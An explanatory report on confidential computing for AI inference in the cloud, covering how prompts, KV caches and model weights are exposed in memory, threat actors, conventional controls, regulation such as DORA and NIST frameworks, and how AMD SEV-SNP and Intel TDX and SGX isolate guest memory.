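# Confidential computing and the protection of data in use for AI workloads in the cloud

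## Data in use and who can read it in a cloud

Confidential computing is a group of hardware techniques that protect data while a computer works on it, even from the company that owns the computer. It matters most in the cloud, where customers rent machines that somebody else owns, repairs and administers. Large language models have given it a new use, because people paste contracts, medical letters and source code into these models, and many developers keep their most valuable product, the trained model, on rented hardware.

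Security engineers sort data into three states. Data at rest sits on a disk or in a backup. Data in transit moves across a network. Data in use sits in a machine's memory, or in the small, fast stores inside the processor (its caches and registers), while a program works on it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) starts from this division. It was published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers. Data at rest and in transit is now routinely encrypted, but data in use is not. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual result, in which a cloud stores and moves a file in encrypted form, then decrypts it to process it.

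Decryption is hard to avoid when a processor computes on data. Ordinary encryption turns a number into a string of bits with no usable relation to the original, so multiplying two encrypted numbers would produce nonsense. Inference, which means running a trained model on an input, is mostly multiplication that combines the numbers representing the input with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion and concludes that inference needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Training, which sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against example data, needs the same access and exposes the examples too. Cryptographers have schemes for arithmetic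 on encrypted numbers, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for inference at the scale and speed that AI services require.

### The layers of a cloud machine

The host is a physical server together with the cloud operator's software. The operator's hypervisor software divides the server into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer with its own operating system. A customer's virtual machine is called a guest. Firmware, which is code that manufacturers build into chips and circuit boards, runs beneath the other software and starts before any operating system. The central processor (CPU) runs general software, while graphics processors (GPUs) do the heavy arithmetic for AI models and have their own memory. Data travels between the CPU and GPUs over PCIe, a standard connection inside the server. GPUs in the same server often exchange data directly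 over a faster link, such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

Each layer controls the ones above it. The hypervisor allocates memory to the guests, so in an ordinary cloud it can also read that memory. Encrypting a database inside the guest gives a customer little protection from the hypervisor, because the decryption key is in the same memory once the database is open. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues that protection must be in the lowest layer possible, the hardware itself, because a breach at a lower layer can undo the security of any layer above it.

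### One request, from keyboard to answer

When a hospital secretary pastes a patient's letter into a hosted language model and asks for a summary, the browser encrypts the letter with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, before sending it. Someone tapping the cable would see only scrambled bytes. But TLS ends at the machine that holds the matching key, which for a hosted model ordinarily belongs to the service. That machine decrypts the letter and holds it in memory as plain text.

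Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) identifies two places in the company's service where software has to handle readable user text. An API server receives and prepares the prompt, and an inference server runs the model. Only the inference server needs the model weights.

Preparing the letter includes cutting it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into words, and for openly published models the vocabulary is public. *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025) describes this stage in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. One process receives the web request, tokenises the text, and passes the tokens to another process, which holds them in a queue until a scheduler picks them for the next batch. By then the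 letter has been in CPU memory both as text and as token numbers, and it shares the queue and the batch with other users' requests.

The server then copies the tokens over the PCIe link to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPU protections, classes this link as untrusted because whoever controls the host can observe or alter the data that crosses it.

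The GPU processes the whole prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses later to work out which earlier text bears on the next word. The server keeps these in GPU memory as the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. Each new token crosses the PCIe link to the CPU, where the server turns it into text and encrypts it with TLS for the trip back to the hospital. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the prompt, generated tokens, KV cache and weights as data that a conventional server leaves in plaintext in host memory and on the connections between chips. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing vendor, but the list follows from how the machines operate, and rival accounts of the same path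 agree with it.

The secretary gets the summary in seconds, but the data stays on the server for longer. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that the server divides the KV cache into blocks of 16 tokens and returns them to a free pool when a request ends, with their contents still usable. A later request that begins with the same text can reuse them, which saves time, and the server removes the old contents only when it needs the space. vLLM does this by default.

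The cache is also large. In a model with 32 layers, eight key-value pairs per token in each layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and two bytes per number, Gordic's formula gives 2 × 16 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 64 kilobytes, for each 16-token block in each layer. That is 2 megabytes per block across the model, so the cache for a 10,000-token patient file takes about 1.3 gigabytes. Big services move caches of this size between machines or keep them in shared storage. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), these services almost always do so in plaintext, because encrypting so much data would slow the replies.

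Luo and colleagues rebuilt users' prompts from the cached keys and values and the model's weights. A provider that serves its own model has both. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, two different prompts lead to different internal states with probability one. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. They also wrote a program that recovers the exact text from the states at a single layer. The program needs the state at every position in the text, and the proof does not cover models whose numbers the operator has rounded to fewer bits, as is common in serving. Even so, it seems wise to treat every intermediate number as being as sensitive as the prompt.

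Weights are exposed for longer than other data in use. In the usual arrangement, which Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) describe in *CloakLM*, the server loads the weights once at startup and keeps them in GPU memory, unencrypted and unchanged, for as long as the service runs. Jain and colleagues worry more about inference than training because during training the weights change constantly and sit in a few tightly managed clusters. That priority is reasonable for a finished commercial model. For a model with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the possibility of hiding the weights from the start of training, even from the company that owns them.

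### Who could read the memory

Another tenant of the same cloud is the weakest attacker. The hypervisor is supposed to keep guests apart, so this attacker needs either a flaw in the hypervisor or a shared component that leaks information. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) summarises PromptPeek, an attack that exploits such a leak. A server may favour requests whose opening text is already in its cache, and an ordinary user who watches the order of replies can use this to reconstruct what other people typed. Jain and colleagues describe a similar hardware threat, in which a GPU may be able to access the memory of another GPU on the same high-speed connection.

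An intruder who takes over the host gains the operator's powers, and control of the GPU driver allows many attacks that are hard to notice. Jain and colleagues cite TunnelS, an attack that copies GPU memory out over the PCIe link when the link is idle, while the model keeps answering queries.

Many clouds restrict which staff can log in to customers' machines, but logging in is only one way to reach the data on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the operator can also use administrative interfaces to duplicate a machine or change its security settings.

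Someone with physical access, such as a technician or a thief in the data centre, can attack the hardware directly. In the Hermes attack, researchers reconstructed a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects confidential computing to withstand some physical attacks, including malicious devices plugged into a port and eavesdropping on the connection between processor and memory. It excludes attacks that require long, invasive access to the chip, such as scraping it open or probing it with an electron microscope.

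A government with legal power over a cloud operator can order it to hand over any data it can read. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that services built on confidential computing put user queries beyond the reach of a subpoena. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, is more cautious. It concludes that the technology alone does not satisfy section 19.6 of SecNumCloud 3.2, the part of the French cloud security standard that deals with protection from non-European law. The two positions are closer than they look. An operator that cannot read a prompt cannot hand it over today, but a government might also pressure the people who write the next software update to make prompts readable.

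### Three parties who do not trust each other

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe inference as involving three parties. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and internal design from the other two. The data owner, here the hospital, wants to hide the prompts and answers from the other two. The infrastructure provider has little of its own to hide in the computation, but it wants to host the work and be able to assure its customers that it cannot see their models or data.

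The provider also faces risks. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that a customer's program may be malicious and may try to break out of its virtual machine into the host. If the provider cannot look into the virtual machine, it cannot easily police what runs there.

Who plays which role depends on the arrangement. When a developer rents GPUs from a cloud company and sells access to its model, the developer, the cloud company and the customer are separate parties. When a cloud company serves its own model, a hospital using it has only one organisation to worry about. A hospital that runs an openly published model on a rented machine needs to protect only its letters, because the weights are already public. If a developer installs a proprietary model in a bank's own data centre, the developer fears that the bank, which owns the machines,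 will copy the weights.

### What confidential computing means

The Consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a processor that prevents other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing the memory and code inside it. "Attested" means the hardware issues a signed report of the code and settings the environment started with, so a customer can check them before sending anything secret. The Consortium added "attested" to the definition in November 2022. The definition doesn't require a cloud, a particular kind of processor, or encryption, though most products use encryption.

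The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make spying by the machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack", and it concedes that some attackers, including states, weigh the costs differently. It says on its website that the customer must still trust at least the hardware manufacturer and whoever is responsible for the code inside the TEE.

Opinions differ on how much protection AI workloads need for data in use. Some think encrypted storage and networks, strict access rules and enforceable contracts already protect most customers well enough. Advocates of hardware isolation want prompts, training data and weights kept inside TEEs, on GPUs as well as CPUs, where the operator cannot read them. Others treat such hardware as one component and want a complete service whose software outsiders can inspect and check against what is running. A fourth group, mostly cryptographers,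 would compute on the data without ever decrypting it, even though this is much slower.

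## The case for encrypted storage and networks, access rules and contracts

Most organisations that put sensitive data in the cloud protect it without special hardware for data in use. They encrypt disks and network connections, limit who can log in and what each account can reach, install security updates and keep logs. The cloud operator also promises by contract not to look at their data, and they rely on auditors to check that the operator runs its service as promised. A hospital buying access to a hosted language model would add terms about AI, such as how long the provider may keep prompts and whether it may train on them.

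People who think these measures are enough can accept that the operator is able to read the hospital's letters in memory. They argue that other problems should take priority because they happen far more often and hardware isolation does little about them.

### How attackers get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries over roughly a year ending in autumn 2025. The telecoms company compiles the report each year from the records of almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, and counts only cases where investigators confirmed that data reached somebody unauthorised. Leaving aside mistakes and insiders who abused their access, attackers first got in through software flaws 31% of the time and through stolen credentials, such as passwords, 13% of the time. According to Help Net Security's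 *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the report's 19 years that credential theft was not the most common way in. Attackers also use credentials later in an attack, and Passwork, which sells password software, gives Verizon's figure for credential abuse at any stage as 39% of breaches.

A TEE does little against stolen passwords or flaws in web applications. A thief who logs in with a nurse's password gets whatever the nurse would get, because the service decrypts records for anyone with a valid login and would do the same inside a TEE. A flaw in a web application can let an attacker run commands inside the customer's virtual machine. If the whole virtual machine runs in a TEE, the attacker is then inside the TEE with the data.

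Bad settings are the other recurring cause. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security checklists, draws on Verizon's data. In 83% of the incidents where attackers gained higher privileges, they did not need to exploit a software vulnerability, and CIS blames misconfiguration and excessive permissions. CIS's data protection guidance attributes the "vast majority" of data loss to user error and poorly understood rules for handling data. That looks too strong, since Verizon files only 8% of breaches under miscellaneous errors, although it sees some human element in 62%.

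Much routine security work remains undone. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median fix took 43 days. An organisation with money for one more security project could reasonably spend it on this work. Verizon similarly argues that the rise of AI-assisted attacks calls for "refinement, not revolution".

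Verizon reports that 45% of employees now regularly use AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reach AI services through accounts their employer doesn't control. They upload source code most often. If a hospital secretary pastes a patient's letter into a personal account, the hospital's contract with its approved provider doesn't cover the letter, and that provider's hardware can't protect it.

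These numbers make a stronger case for access rules and patching than for contracts. Suppliers or their products played a part in 48% of breaches, up 60% in one year. Only 23% of outside companies whose cloud accounts lacked properly secured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) fixed the problem completely. Half of the findings of weak passwords and wrong permissions were still open after almost eight months. Many of these suppliers presumably had contracts that required them to keep data safe.

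### Whether operators read memory

Conventional controls are weakest against theft by the cloud operator, so it matters how often such theft happens. Verizon's key findings contain no case of a cloud operator stealing a customer's data by reading its memory. The nearest category is privilege misuse, where people abuse their legitimate access. It made up 3% of breaches, down from 7% the year before, and the figure does not distinguish cloud technicians from the victim's own employees.

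The German Banking Industry Committee and German Insurance Association's *Position paper on the implementation of DORA's Encryption in Use requirement* (2025) takes a similar view. (DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is the EU's law on technology risk in finance.) It calls classic attacks on memory "rare". These attacks take specialist knowledge, and the attacker must already have beaten several other defences. The two associations represent firms that would have to pay for new protection, but nothing in Verizon's data contradicts them.

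Their reasoning applies much better to outsiders than to the operator. An outsider has to break in and work down to the hypervisor, whereas the operator's administrators may already have access to it. A hypervisor can also copy a guest's memory without leaving any trace inside the guest, so the customer's logs could look normal.

Most data thieves reveal themselves because they want money. Ransomware figured in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, and a ransom demand alerts the victim. Spies try to stay hidden, and their share of breaches varies by industry. Verizon attributes 3% of breaches in finance to espionage, but 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education. A bank can therefore take more comfort from breach statistics than a university can. A company holding the weights of a leading AI model should probably take less comfort than either, since a rival state would want to copy the weights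 without being noticed.

AI may also make memory attacks more common. The German associations say attackers might use AI to search a machine's memory automatically for sensitive data. They still conclude that established measures suffice, but don't explain why these would stop such an attack. The evidence so far mildly supports their conclusion. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon examined involved uncommon techniques, and most of it did what existing malware already did. But the data end in late 2025, and Verizon reports early signs in 2026 that AI is speeding up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

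### What conventional controls offer

Storage and network encryption works on almost any device. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, the catalogue from which US federal agencies choose their security controls. Its entry on data in transit applies to servers, laptops, printers, copiers and fax machines. TEEs, by contrast, exist only on certain processors and in certain cloud services. The German associations add that mobile apps and online banking run on customers' own devices, where encryption of data in use is not established.

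Auditors also know what to look for, because every control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has a number and a short statement of what the organisation must do. Evidence for one scheme often serves for another. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE SC-8* matches the NIST control on transmitted data with the same control at the moderate and high levels of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. The company, which sells compliance tools, says in *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 SC-4* that a firm certified under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, already holds evidence for 163 of 300 NIST controls.

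Vendors of confidential computing expect to make audits easier still. In TechTarget's *AI, analytics push data-in-use protection up priority list*, the trade journalist Sean Michael Kerner says that the records TEEs produce automatically reduce manual checking. He may be right, but an auditor would first have to know which measurements a good record should contain, and the German associations complained in 2025 that practical experience with the technology was lacking.

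The conventional side's own list of proven measures begins with hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store and use cryptographic keys, for example in payment systems. This is an odd first item, because such a module is itself a small, isolated place for data in use. It can protect the key to a patient's file but can't run a language model on the file. The other measures are separating sensitive systems from others, strict access control, secure runtime environments and monitoring. These are useful for AI, but they leave the prompt readable from the host.

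Contracts are supposed to cover that gap. NIST's guidance on transmitted data advises customers of commercial networks to obtain controls, and assurance that they work, through "appropriate contracting vehicles", and to add their own compensating controls if they can't. A contract can give the customer a right to audit and a claim for damages. It also gives the operator a reason to watch its own staff, because it could lose many customers over one publicised case. These protections work best when a violation is discovered and money can repair the harm. A contract cannot excuse an operator from a lawful government order.

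### How the rules came to cover two states of data

The gap is clearest in SP 800-53. Control SC-8 requires protection for transmitted information, and SC-28 requires it for information at rest, which NIST defines as "the state of information when it is not in process or in transit". Neither control covers data in use. Encryption is a standard expectation for data in transit and at rest. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, lists both kinds of encryption in the moderate and high baselines, the sets of controls that agencies start from for systems at those sensitivity levels.

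The catalogue also covers running programs. Control SC-4 requires systems to prevent data left in shared memory and caches from leaking to another user. *SC-39 Process Isolation* requires each running process to have its own separate domain and mentions sandboxing and virtualisation as ways to isolate it. These controls protect data in use from other users and processes, but they depend on the operating system or hypervisor to enforce the separation, and in a cloud the hypervisor belongs to the operator.

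NIST treated a provider's staff as a possible threat, but only to stored or transmitted data. Under one optional addition to the catalogue, organisations keep exclusive control of their encryption keys so that an outside provider's staff cannot decrypt the data. NIST suggests encrypting and decrypting the data inside the organisation. That works well for backups, which the provider never needs to read. A provider that runs a language model has to process the unencrypted text, so the same reasoning would lead an organisation to run the model in-house. A hospital could do that with an openly published model, if the model were good enough and the hospital could afford the machines and staff.

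Other frameworks had the same gap. When NIST added data in use to its shorter Cybersecurity Framework in 2024, it also listed the closest existing rules elsewhere, and myctrl.tools' *PR.DS-10* reproduces the list. The nearest match in the framework's previous version, 1.1, was an outcome about preventing data leaks. The matches in the Cloud Controls Matrix, a checklist from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, were controls on sensitive data in general, remote working and data loss from staff devices. The matches in ISO 27001 include segregation of duties and acceptable use of information. All of these are broad rules that someone could stretch to cover memory.

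PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, also has requirements for card numbers in storage (3.5.1) and crossing public networks (4.2.1). ControlMap's *Data Protection*, a third-party guide, lists both under data protection. CIS describes encryption at rest and in transit as a regulatory requirement for most controlled data, but does not say the same about data in use.

The standards don't explain the omission, but two reasons seem likely. The first is that encrypting memory in use was impractical for a long time, and an auditor can't sensibly require a feature that ordinary servers lack. Bartock and colleagues credit recent advances with making it possible. The second is that customers had already decided to trust the operator and had written that trust into a contract. Ubuntu's *Confidential computing and the new regulatory focus on data in use* says this arrangement is acceptable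 for many workloads, even though the company behind the Ubuntu operating system sells support for confidential computing.

### What has changed since 2024

NIST (2024) published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework in February. It lists protection of data in use as a separate outcome, PR.DS-10, alongside those for data at rest and in transit, but does not prescribe methods. Cloudaware's *PR.DS-10* gives two examples of how to meet it: remove confidential data from processors and memory as soon as it is no longer needed, and protect data in use from other users and processes on the same platform. Neither example mentions the people who run the platform. The advice to clear memory has some practical effect for AI services, because vLLM keeps old cache contents by default. A provider could follow it by changing a setting, without new hardware.

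EU financial firms face firmer rules under DORA, which has applied since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the technical detail. Article 6 requires firms to write an encryption policy with rules for "the encryption of data in use, where necessary". If encryption in use isn't possible, the firm must process the data in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, call for encryption in use only where a firm's risk assessment makes it appropriate, and allow other measures where it is too complex.

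In December 2025, a software maker asked whether DORA requires encryption of data being processed in memory. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, rejected the question in *3476* on the grounds that Article 6 is already clear. That leaves each firm and its own supervisor to decide what "where necessary" means in Article 6. The German Banking Industry Committee and German Insurance Association want supervisors to accept established controls as equivalent, and the article's wording leaves room for that request.

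Their July 2025 argument that encryption in use was not technically feasible for large language models is now weaker. It is still fair for computing directly on encrypted data at full scale, but Article 6 also accepts a separated environment, and vendors now sell TEEs that extend to the GPUs on which models run. As such products spread, a bank will find it harder to write "not possible" in its policy. The Commission also expects firms to keep up with leading practices, so a risk assessment from 2025 will eventually need updating.

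Cloud certification has changed less. SP 800-53 includes a control, SC-49, that requires hardware-enforced separation between security domains. According to CSF Tools' *SC-49*, the control was new in the 2020 revision and is in none of the baselines, so it applies only if an agency selects it. NIST added three controls to the catalogue in August 2025, none of them in the family that covers encryption and isolation.

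The draft by Bartock and colleagues is a clearer sign of official interest. NIST took comments on it from 29 May to 13 July 2026. It describes a prototype that runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data inside a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. The prototype releases the decryption key only after attestation. One of the draft's three authors works for Intel, which makes processors that support confidential virtual machines. The draft describes the prototype as "only one possible way" to solve the problem and does not require anyone to copy it.

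### Whether any rule requires it

TechTarget says several frameworks "now explicitly require data-in-use protection", naming the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), PCI DSS, DORA and the Cybersecurity Framework. The table shows whether each of the five has this requirement, and covers other documents that vendors like to cite. Its entries for the GDPR, the AI Act, the British and Chinese documents and the US zero trust guide are based on Ubuntu's article.

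| Rule | What it provides on data in use | Does it bind? | Does it name hardware isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Appropriate cybersecurity for high-risk systems throughout their lifecycle | Yes, but duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest | No |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Appropriate measures, including encryption, and lasting confidentiality of processing systems | Yes | No |
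| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | No lingering of sensitive authentication data in memory, by TechTarget's account | Yes, through contracts in the card industry | No |
| DORA technical standards of the European Commission | Encryption in use "where necessary"; otherwise a separated environment or equivalent measures | Yes, for EU financial firms | No |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, from NIST | Protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability, by any method | No | No |
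| SP 800-53, control SC-49 | Separation between security domains that the organisation defines | Only if an agency selects it | Yes |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority, SS2/21 | Robust controls for data in memory | It sets out what the supervisor expects of firms | No |
| US Federal Zero Trust Data Security Guide | Discussion of isolated computation | No, it is guidance | Yes, confidential computing |
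| Draft by Bartock and colleagues | A working prototype for AI inference | No | Yes |
| China's GB/T 45230-2025 | A general framework for confidential computing | No, it is a recommended standard | Yes |

DORA comes closest to supporting TechTarget's claim, but its duty depends on a risk assessment and allows alternatives. The Cybersecurity Framework explicitly covers data in use, but it is voluntary, as National Law Review's *NIST Expands Cybersecurity Framework with Release of Version 2.0* (2024) explains, although state and federal rules increasingly refer to it. The GDPR binds nearly everyone who handles personal data in the EU but lets them choose the measures. The PCI DSS rule, as TechTarget describes it, concerns deleting data from memory after use, not encrypting it during use.

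No rule in the table that binds organisations by default mentions hardware isolation, so a compliance officer who is told that the law now requires confidential computing should ask which article requires it. Regulators often avoid naming technologies on purpose, though, so the omission doesn't mean that they consider conventional controls sufficient in every case. A supervisor could decide that a particular bank's use of AI needs more without any change to the rules.

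### Deciding for a particular workload

Both sides agree that protection should depend on the workload. In a commentary urging security chiefs to adopt confidential computing, SC Media says that not every workload needs it and that it doesn't replace compliance frameworks. The German associations accept stricter protection for customer interactions and AI-supported decisions than for drafting training materials. The two sides disagree about sensitive work, where a customer can find out a good deal.

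A customer can start by listing who must not see the data. If the list contains only criminals and the customer's own staff, breach statistics are a reasonable guide, and conventional controls address the most likely problems. If it includes the cloud operator, or a government that can give the operator orders, Verizon's numbers are nearly useless, because victims can't detect that kind of access and it could be common even if few cases are recorded.

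A test can then replace some of the argument. The customer could send a marked prompt to the service and have an independent tester, with the rights of an ordinary administrator at the provider, try to copy it out of memory, for example by taking a snapshot of the machine, attaching a debugging tool or going through the GPU driver. If the provider's access rules stopped the attempt, or an alarm went off and the customer heard about it, that would be much better evidence than a certificate. If the tester copied the prompt and nobody noticed, the customer would have only the contract for protection. A provider might refuse the test, which would also be informative. Passing it wouldn't show that the data is protected if the operator decides as a company to read it, because the operator can rewrite its own access rules.

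The harm a leak would do matters as much as how likely it is. Damages can compensate a retailer for a leaked price list that would have expired in a month, but they can't make a patient's diagnosis private again or recall a developer's model weights once somebody has copied them. For data like these, a customer that counts the cloud operator as a threat has good reason to want stronger protection than a promise, provided that the protection works and doesn't cost too much.

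Better records would help everybody else decide whether they need confidential computing. Contributors to Verizon's breach report could record whether an insider worked for the victim or for its cloud provider, and whether the data came from disk, the network or memory. Cloud operators could publish how often their staff access the memory of customers' machines, and why.

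## The case for isolating computation inside the processor

An administrator who takes a snapshot of an ordinary virtual machine gets a readable copy of its memory. With confidential computing, the snapshot is encrypted and unreadable to the administrator, because the key stays in a part of the processor that no software can read. Chipmakers, cloud companies and NIST's draft base their case on this difference. Isolation hardware blocks the operator from reading data that a contract would only forbid them to read, and it gives the customer a signed report to check that the protection is in place.

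In *AMD SEV-SNP*, the paper that introduced its current design, AMD (2020) gave two reasons for isolating computation inside the processor. Customers may want to keep their data from the cloud provider's administrators, and they may want less exposure to bugs in the provider's software. The second reason applies even to customers who fully trust the provider's staff.

Cloud companies have their own reasons to like the idea. In its white paper on Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a rival design, Intel stresses that the cloud company still manages the machine's resources, deciding when each guest runs and how much memory it gets, and can shut a guest down. The company can also offer this protection to customers who would otherwise keep sensitive work in-house. Microsoft announced virtual machines with TDX in April 2023, and Google has published its own security review of TDX 1.5.

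Bartock and colleagues expect hospitals, banks and governments to benefit most, and they suggest that organisations could share sensitive data more safely on such machines. But they say the protection holds only "under normal operation" and on a platform with current patches and a successful attestation. A customer who never checks the machine doesn't know whether these conditions are met.

### Keeping the host out of memory

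AMD introduced the first version of its design, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), in 2016. SEV gives each virtual machine its own encryption key. A hardware random number generator creates the key, and the processor keeps it in registers that software cannot read. An encryption engine encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so a hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory sees only encrypted data (ciphertext).

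Data is in plain text inside the processor, as Intel (2026) confirms for its own chips in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*. This lets existing programs run unchanged, but the processor needs other ways to keep the host out of its caches and registers. For example, when a guest pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the guest's last values would otherwise still be in the registers. AMD's processors encrypt those values at each switch. On Intel's, a program called the TDX module saves them to protected memory and wipes the registers before the hypervisor runs.

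Intel's processors number their memory keys and carry the key's number in the upper bits of each memory address. They reserve a range of these numbers for confidential guests and raise an error if the hypervisor tries to use one.

Encryption alone doesn't stop tampering, because someone without the key can still overwrite memory. Suppose a hospital removes a dismissed employee from the list of people who may query a model. The hypervisor can't read the list, but if it saved the encrypted page before the removal, it could put the old page back, and the guest would decrypt it without detecting the change. This is called a replay attack. AMD's early versions didn't prevent it because they assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might have bugs but wouldn't attack its guests on purpose.

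AMD dropped that assumption with SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), which first shipped in processors in 2021, as Singh notes in *SEV-SNP Overview*. Its main addition is the Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory that guests may use. Each entry records the page's owner and the guest address where the page belongs. The processor checks the table on every write, so only the owner can change a page, and the hypervisor's attempt to restore the old employee list fails. The hypervisor can assign pages to guests and take them back through special instructions, but it can't edit the table directly. Because SEV-SNP's guarantees depend on this table, the attack on it in *RMPocalypse* (2025) compromised all of them on three generations of AMD processors.

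A subtler attack uses the tables that translate a guest's addresses into physical ones. The hypervisor maintains these tables, so it could redirect an address to a different page, and the guest would find only part of what it had written. To prevent this, AMD requires the guest to accept each page the hypervisor assigns, using an instruction that works only on the guest's own memory. For example, the guest may have accepted physical page X at address A. If the hypervisor then assigns page Y to the same address and redirects A to Y, the processor detects that the guest never accepted Y and raises an error. Because the guest has already accepted a page for A, it can conclude that the host is attacking it and shut down. This defense works only if the guest's software never accepts the same address twice.

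Intel reaches a similar result with the TDX module, which it signs and which runs from reserved memory in a special processor mode. The hypervisor has to call the module to create, run or delete a confidential guest. The module manages the address tables for the guest's private memory, encrypts them with the guest's key, and makes sure no page belongs to two guests.

Intel's processors also keep an ownership bit for each small line of memory. A host that tries to read a line belonging to a confidential guest gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. AMD's original design let the host read the ciphertext freely. Because the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same bytes, an observer could learn about the data by watching for repetition. AMD has since added Ciphertext Hiding to its Zen 5 processors, as it explains in its response to *SNPeek*, a research paper on such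 leaks.

TDX has two modes of memory protection. The weaker one relies on the ownership bit and access checks. The stronger one also stores a 28-bit code, computed with a secret key, alongside each line of memory and checks it on every read. A random change would go undetected about once in 268 million attempts, and a failed check ends the guest. The code takes up space otherwise used for correcting memory errors, which makes the machine somewhat less reliable. A customer who only asks a cloud company whether TDX is on won't learn which mode it uses.

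A guest exchanges data with the network, disks and other devices through memory pages that it marks as shared, which its private key doesn't protect. AMD therefore tells customers to encrypt their network traffic and disks in the usual way. In the basic designs, a GPU is also outside the protected boundary, so a confidential virtual machine alone isn't enough to isolate a large AI model.

### From small enclaves to whole virtual machines

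Intel's first design for servers, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), appeared in 2015 and was much narrower. It lets a program put part of itself in an enclave that even the operating system can't read. A hospital could put the code that decrypts and scores a patient's record in the enclave and leave the web server, the database and Linux outside. The trusted computing base, everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, then shrinks to the processor, its firmware and a few thousand lines of the hospital's own code.

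Developers had to redesign their programs to get this benefit. They decided which parts were sensitive and controlled everything that crossed the enclave boundary, and enclave code couldn't call the operating system directly. Early chips also set aside only 128 megabytes for all the enclaves on a machine. A language model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, or 125 times as much. Later server chips raised the limit so much that size stopped being the main obstacle, but developers still had to redesign their programs. In 2021 Intel dropped SGX from its desktop processors and kept it on servers.

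Confidential virtual machines avoid most of that work because the customer can move a whole operating system and its programs into the protected area. Many older systems can move too. SEV-SNP lets a guest divide its memory into four privilege levels, and a small program at the highest level can handle security tasks for an operating system that has no support for them. This is useful for AI because a model server such as vLLM depends on Python, hundreds of libraries and a GPU driver that runs inside the operating system. Splitting all of that up for an enclave would be a very large project.

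Isolating a whole virtual machine requires a bigger trusted computing base. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* lists its components as the Intel platform, the TDX module and the whole software stack inside the guest. The Linux kernel alone has about 40 million lines of source code, although any one machine runs only a small part of them. A flaw in any privileged part of the trusted computing base can still expose the data.

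Operating systems are also vulnerable because their developers assumed that the underlying machine would behave correctly. In AMD's example, a guest asks how much memory it needs to save the processor's state. A malicious hypervisor could answer with too small a number, causing the processor to write past the end of the space the guest had set aside. The hypervisor could also send the guest an "invalid instruction" error after a simple addition, which an operating system wouldn't normally expect. SEV-SNP has optional defences against both, but customers who don't know about them may not turn them on.

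For a small secret, such as the key that signs a bank's payments, SGX still looks like the better design, since an expert can review a few thousand lines of code. Nobody can review a whole Linux system with that much care. Of the two, only the virtual machine is practical for AI services, so much depends on how small and stable the customer can make the guest's software. A guest that contains a stripped-down kernel, one model server and no way to log in is much easier to defend than a general-purpose machine with the same protection.

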